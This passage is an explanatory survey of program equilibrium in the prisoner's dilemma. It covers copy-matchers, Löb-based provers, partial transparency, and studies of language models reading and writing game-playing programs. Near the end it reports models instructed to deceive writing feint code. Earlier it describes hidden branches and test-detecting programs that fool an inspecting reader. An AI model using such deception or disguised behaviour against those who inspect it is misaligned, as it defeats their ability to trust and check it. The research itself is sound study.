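Preston McAfee described a cooperating program of this kind in 1984, and J. V. Howard described another in 1988. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his in BASIC, while McAfee used the theory of computable functions. Ariel Rubinstein studied the same setting in a 1998 book, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. In 1987, Ken Binmore also discussed players who exchange their code, but he still thought it irrational to cooperate.

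### Cooperating only with an exact copy

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all arrived at essentially the same program:

1. Compare the other program's text with your own.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Line 1 needs the program's own text, which the program can produce using known techniques for writing code that reproduces itself. If Eva and Farid both submit this copy-matcher, the texts are identical and each of them gets $200. If Eva submits anything else, Farid's program defects and she gets at most $100. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium.

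Suppose Eva tries to get $300 by adding a line to the top of her program: "If the other program is the copy-matcher, defect." Her program then defects against Farid's. But the new line makes her text different from his, so his program also defects, and she gets $100.

Farid's program doesn't work out what Eva's line does. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, it would also defect if she had added a comment that didn't change what her program does. A code-reading predictor, by contrast, fills the box for any program that will take one box, however the programmer wrote it.

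Barasz and colleagues call the copy-matcher CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. Two people who had the same idea but wrote it in different programming languages would get $100 each. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them in advance.

Programs that check each other's text can also enforce an unequal bargain. Suppose Eva's program always cooperates with the exact text of Farid's, Farid's cooperates with the exact text of Eva's three times out of four, and each defects against any other text. Eva gets 0.75 × 200 = $150 on average, and Farid gets 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 300 = $225. Neither owner can gain by switching programs, because the other's program would then defect and the one who switched would get at most $100.

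This is an instance of a general result. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, program equilibria can produce any combination of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player at least what they could guarantee for themselves. The result doesn't predict which bargain Eva and Farid will reach.

### Running the other program

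A less strict program could run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, they keep running each other forever, as the contrary program and a simulating predictor did.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way for two programs to simulate each other without looping forever. Each program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs always cooperate, because a run in the chain eventually cooperates unconditionally and every earlier run copies it. With a 1% probability, the chain has 100 runs on average.

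Against this program, a program that always defects gets $300 in 1% of games and $100 in the rest, for an average of $102. A hidden branch in Eva's program does no better, because Farid's program triggers the branch when it runs hers.

### Cooperating only on a proof

A program can also reason about the other's code without running it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program that searches for a proof of up to k characters:

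1. Go through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order.
2. If one of them is a valid proof that the other program cooperates with this one, cooperate.
3. If none of them is, defect.

They call the program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", but here it is called the prover. Barasz and colleagues had studied a version without the length limit, called FairBot. Practical proof-finding software searches much more efficiently, but the alphabetical search makes the program easy to define.

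Nobody can exploit a prover as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If the prover cooperates, it has found a proof that the other program cooperates, so the other program does cooperate and the prover's owner never gets the $0.

When Eva's and Farid's programs are both provers, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Both cooperate if k is large enough, although this circularity might seem to make both searches fail and both programs defect. Slepnev, who wrote the short "agent" and "world" version of Newcomb's problem, was the first to show this for provers without a length limit.

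The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, then it proves S.

Let E be the sentence "Eva's program cooperates" and F the sentence "Farid's program cooperates". The argument is:

1. If F is provable, Eva's program finds the proof and cooperates, so E is true. This follows from her code, so the system can prove it.
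2. Likewise, the system can prove that if E is provable, F is true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "E and F" can easily turn it into a proof of E and a proof of F. So the system can prove that if "E and F" is provable, then "E and F" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "E and F".
5. Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem applies to a sentence only if the system can prove that the sentence would be true if it were provable. The system can't prove this for most sentences, but it can here because a proof that the programs cooperate would make them cooperate.

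The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L says "if L is provable, then S is true". Working inside the system:

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of S.
2. By assumption, if S is provable then S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
3. That is exactly what L says, so the system has now proved L.
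4. Since it has a proof of L, the system can prove that L is provable. S follows.

Barasz and colleagues show that provers can cooperate without having the same text, even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different proof systems.

With a length limit, the proof of cooperation also has to fit into k characters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show that it does for every k above some threshold, and they had a computer check the proof. They don't calculate the threshold, so someone who wanted to run two provers still wouldn't know how large to make k.

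### What the default does

Löb's theorem leads to cooperation here only because the provers cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate, and defect when they don't. Critch and colleagues also define a program that defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Although these programs cooperate by default, the same argument shows that when two of them meet and k is large, each finds a proof that the other will defect. Both then defect, and each owner gets $100.

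With a small k, the friendlier program can also be exploited. If k is 10, it can't prove that even a one-line defector will defect, because no such proof fits into ten characters. It therefore cooperates, and its owner gets nothing. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for that proof. A predictor that fills the box when it runs out of time can be exploited in the same way.

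Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a prover meets its mirror image. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for their proof system, where swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, so one program cooperates and the other defects. No program can exploit the prover, so the prover must be the one that defects. Its owner gets $300 and the other owner gets $0.

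### Why a defecting branch defeats itself

Suppose Farid submits a prover, and Eva submits a program that cooperates with everyone except provers:

1. If the other program is a prover, defect.
2. Otherwise, cooperate.

Farid's program looks for a proof that Eva's program will cooperate with it. That statement is false, because line 1 applies. A sound system cannot prove a false statement, so the search fails whatever the length limit. Farid's program defects, and Eva gets $100. In tests by Duclaux and colleagues, a program like Eva's and the prover also defect against each other.

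Disguising line 1 wouldn't help, because the prover doesn't have to recognise it. The prover cooperates only if it finds a proof, and none exists.

A branch that won't be reached is different. If Eva's line 1 names some program other than Farid's, she will cooperate with him, and there may be a proof of this. A copy-matcher would defect against her because of the extra line, but a prover can ignore the line if it can prove that the line doesn't apply.

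The proof that an opponent will cooperate might be too long for the prover to find. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is the prover's mirror image, and defects only if it finds one. Against the prover itself, this search fails and the program cooperates. To predict this, the prover has to prove, within k characters, that the program's search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Whether a proof that short exists is an open problem. If it doesn't, the prover defects against a program that cooperates.

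An owner who wants cooperation therefore has a reason to keep the code simple, as a one-boxer does when the predictor has a deadline.

### Exploiting programs that cooperate with everyone

The prover cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gives up $100. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and propose a replacement called PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with provers and with copies of itself, and no program can exploit it, but it defects against an unconditional cooperator and gets $300.

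This improvement may seem nasty. LaVictoire and colleagues defend it with a joke about the common cold. You are ill and could stay at home or go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, you and the virus are in a prisoner's dilemma and the virus is cooperating, but nobody thinks you should cooperate in return by going out.

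The example works because the virus doesn't respond to what you will do. In this respect, a program that always cooperates is like a predictor that fills the box for everybody, and even EDT recommends taking both boxes in that case. If the program belongs to a trusting person, though, there may be reasons not to take their money that the payoff table leaves out.

### When the other side sees only part of the program

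Others can read the dispositions of Gauthier's translucent people only imperfectly, so their situation falls between the ordinary game and one with a complete exchange of code. Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to cover such cases. In their version, a program receives a belief instead of the other program's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the other owner might have submitted.

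A transparency map τ determines the belief the other side's program receives, τ(π), for each program π that an owner could submit. If the map always assigns probability 1 to the program actually submitted, the game reduces to the one with complete code. If the map returns the same belief whatever the owner submits, the programs get no information about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an act.

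Between these extremes, the important question is whether an owner can change what their program does without changing what the other side receives. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program π they might submit, every belief μ their program might receive and every act x, there is a program ρ such that:

1. τ(ρ) = τ(π), so the other side receives the same belief about ρ as about π.
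2. When ρ receives μ, it does x.

Duclaux and colleagues state in Theorem 2.11 that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In a pure equilibrium, neither player picks a program or an act at random. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

Here is a small example. Eva and Farid may each submit one of two programs, Steady or Twist:

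| | Steady | Twist |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Plan to cooperate. | Plan to cooperate. |
| Line 2 | Carry out the plan. | Defect anyway. |

Each program receives only line 1 of the other. Line 1 is the same in both, so the belief is always the same, say 50% Steady and 50% Twist. Suppose both owners submit Steady and get $200 each. If Eva switches to Twist, Farid's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so she gets $300. Farid can do the same. Twist and Twist, which pays $100 each, is the only pair from which neither owner gains by switching.

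The general proof follows the same steps. If Eva could do better in a program equilibrium with a different act, given what Farid's program does, then by the definition she has a program that performs this act and that his program can't distinguish from her original one. His program would act as before, so she would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption that the original pair was an equilibrium. Conversely, owners can reproduce any equilibrium of the ordinary game by submitting programs that perform those acts and ignore what they receive.

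If each program could read both lines, Twist could be detected. Farid could submit a copy-matcher or a prover, which would cooperate with a suitable partner and defect against Twist. Complete transparency always makes deviations detectable, because any two different programs then look different.

Showing more of a program helps only if the extra information restricts what the program can do. Suppose each program could also read the name of the other's programming language. If owners can write both Steady and Twist in every language, the theorem still applies, and only mutual defection survives.

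Duclaux and colleagues note that when a reader only watches a program run on sample inputs, the program's owner can still make it behave differently on all other inputs. The test-detecting program exploited this against a predictor that relied on practice rounds.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem when the predictor has only part of the code. If a one-boxing program and a two-boxing program look identical to the predictor, it must treat them alike. The two-boxing program then earns $1,000 more, whether the opaque box is full or empty.

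### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem covers the case in which owners can hide any deviation. To study the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with a library of eight programs. Four of these are the prover, its mirror image, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. The other four run their opponent against simple programs and choose based on the result. The payoffs were 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited.

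With complete transparency, there are three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the programs always cooperate, and in the second, they always defect. The third is a single equilibrium in which owners pick their programs at random, and it produces mutual cooperation 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both owners use the prover with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. The prover deters defection, so a cooperative population can include some programs that cooperate with anyone.

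Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every one ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one particular kind of proof-searching program, 97.5% of the mixtures ended in full cooperation.

They then reduced the transparency, which they measured as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the received belief removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A program cooperated if its belief gave at least a certain probability, which they called the program's caution, to opponents with which it would cooperate.

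A partly transparent program looks most like the programs that resemble it. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways, by how often two programs act differently against the same opponents and by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed:

| Caution | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
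|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and resemblance in behaviour, for example, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled among four programs and cooperated about 20% of the time. Programs with a caution of 1 cooperated only when they were certain, so they needed complete transparency.

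These thresholds depend on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs are. The same open problem affects the prover's response to an unreached branch. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there isn't always a single threshold.

A more serious limitation is that owners could choose from only eight programs. A transparency of 0.48 was enough partly because the library didn't contain a defecting twin for every cooperative program. If owners could write programs like Twist that looked exactly like the cooperative ones, the theorem would apply and full cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium, however much the belief revealed about everything else. The numbers are evidence that partial transparency can be enough in principle, but they don't show how much transparency a real reader would need.

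### Language models as players

Formal provers are hard to use on ordinary software. Large language models can read and write it, but their answers aren't guaranteed to be correct. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well the models predict what a program will do, then had the models write programs to play against one another.

For the reading test, the researchers collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model received the code of one program and had to predict whether that program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

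The most accurate model was OpenAI's o4-mini, which was right about 87.6% of the programs. Removing the comments and replacing the programs' names with meaningless ones barely changed its score, which was 88.0%. Replacing the names of all variables and functions as well lowered it to 84.2%. Some weaker models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for instance, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. The models did worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably score higher on all of these tests.

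Accuracy at this level could support cooperation. Suppose Farid's program cooperates whenever it predicts that Eva's will, and is right with probability a about both cooperators and defectors. If Eva's program cooperates, she gets 200 × a dollars on average. If it defects, she gets 300 × (1 − a) + 100 × a, or 300 − 200 × a. Cooperating pays better if a is above 0.75, which is also EDT's threshold for a Newcomb's problem with $100 and $200 in the boxes. At 0.88, she would average $176 by cooperating and $124 by defecting.

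But the people who wrote the 239 programs weren't trying to deceive a language model. Renaming the variables makes code harder to read but doesn't add any tricks. A programmer who tested hidden branches on the model beforehand could keep the ones it missed, and the model might be right about far fewer than 75% of those.

In the games, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs over ten rounds. In each round, both copies described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program. The two programs then played a ten-step game in which each received the other's current code. Before writing its next program, each copy could also read the code its opponent had submitted in the previous round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each pairing.

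The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. When a player picks up a coin of the other player's colour, the first gains one point and the other loses two. The models had one of three instructions: maximise their score, do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or do so using deception where it helped.

Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting strategies. The models told to avoid deception mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, sometimes copied parts of it, and rarely tried to exploit anything. The models told to use deception attempted exploitation most often, and only they often wrote feints, code designed mainly to mislead the opponent. One of these models wrote a Coin Game program that simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing.

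The deceptive models took some points from the cooperative ones, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents overall. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate a changing population, the models that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable.

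The programs also inspected each other's code most in the first round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat doesn't need to read any code, because it can respond to a defection in the next step. In a one-shot game, a program that misses a hidden branch in its opponent's code can't respond later. The results are therefore better evidence of how language models handle repeated games than of whether they can reach a program equilibrium in a one-shot game.

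Lin and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, propose using a language model as an approximate interpreter of other players' programs. They point out that, by Rice's theorem, no method can verify every program, and that formal methods are sensitive to small changes in how someone writes the code. In their system, a model reads the opponent's program and repeatedly revises its own in response, using scores and software test results. An approximate reader can handle programs that a prover can't, but its owner loses the guarantee against exploitation. They tested their system on coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task, where a player has little to gain from a hidden branch.
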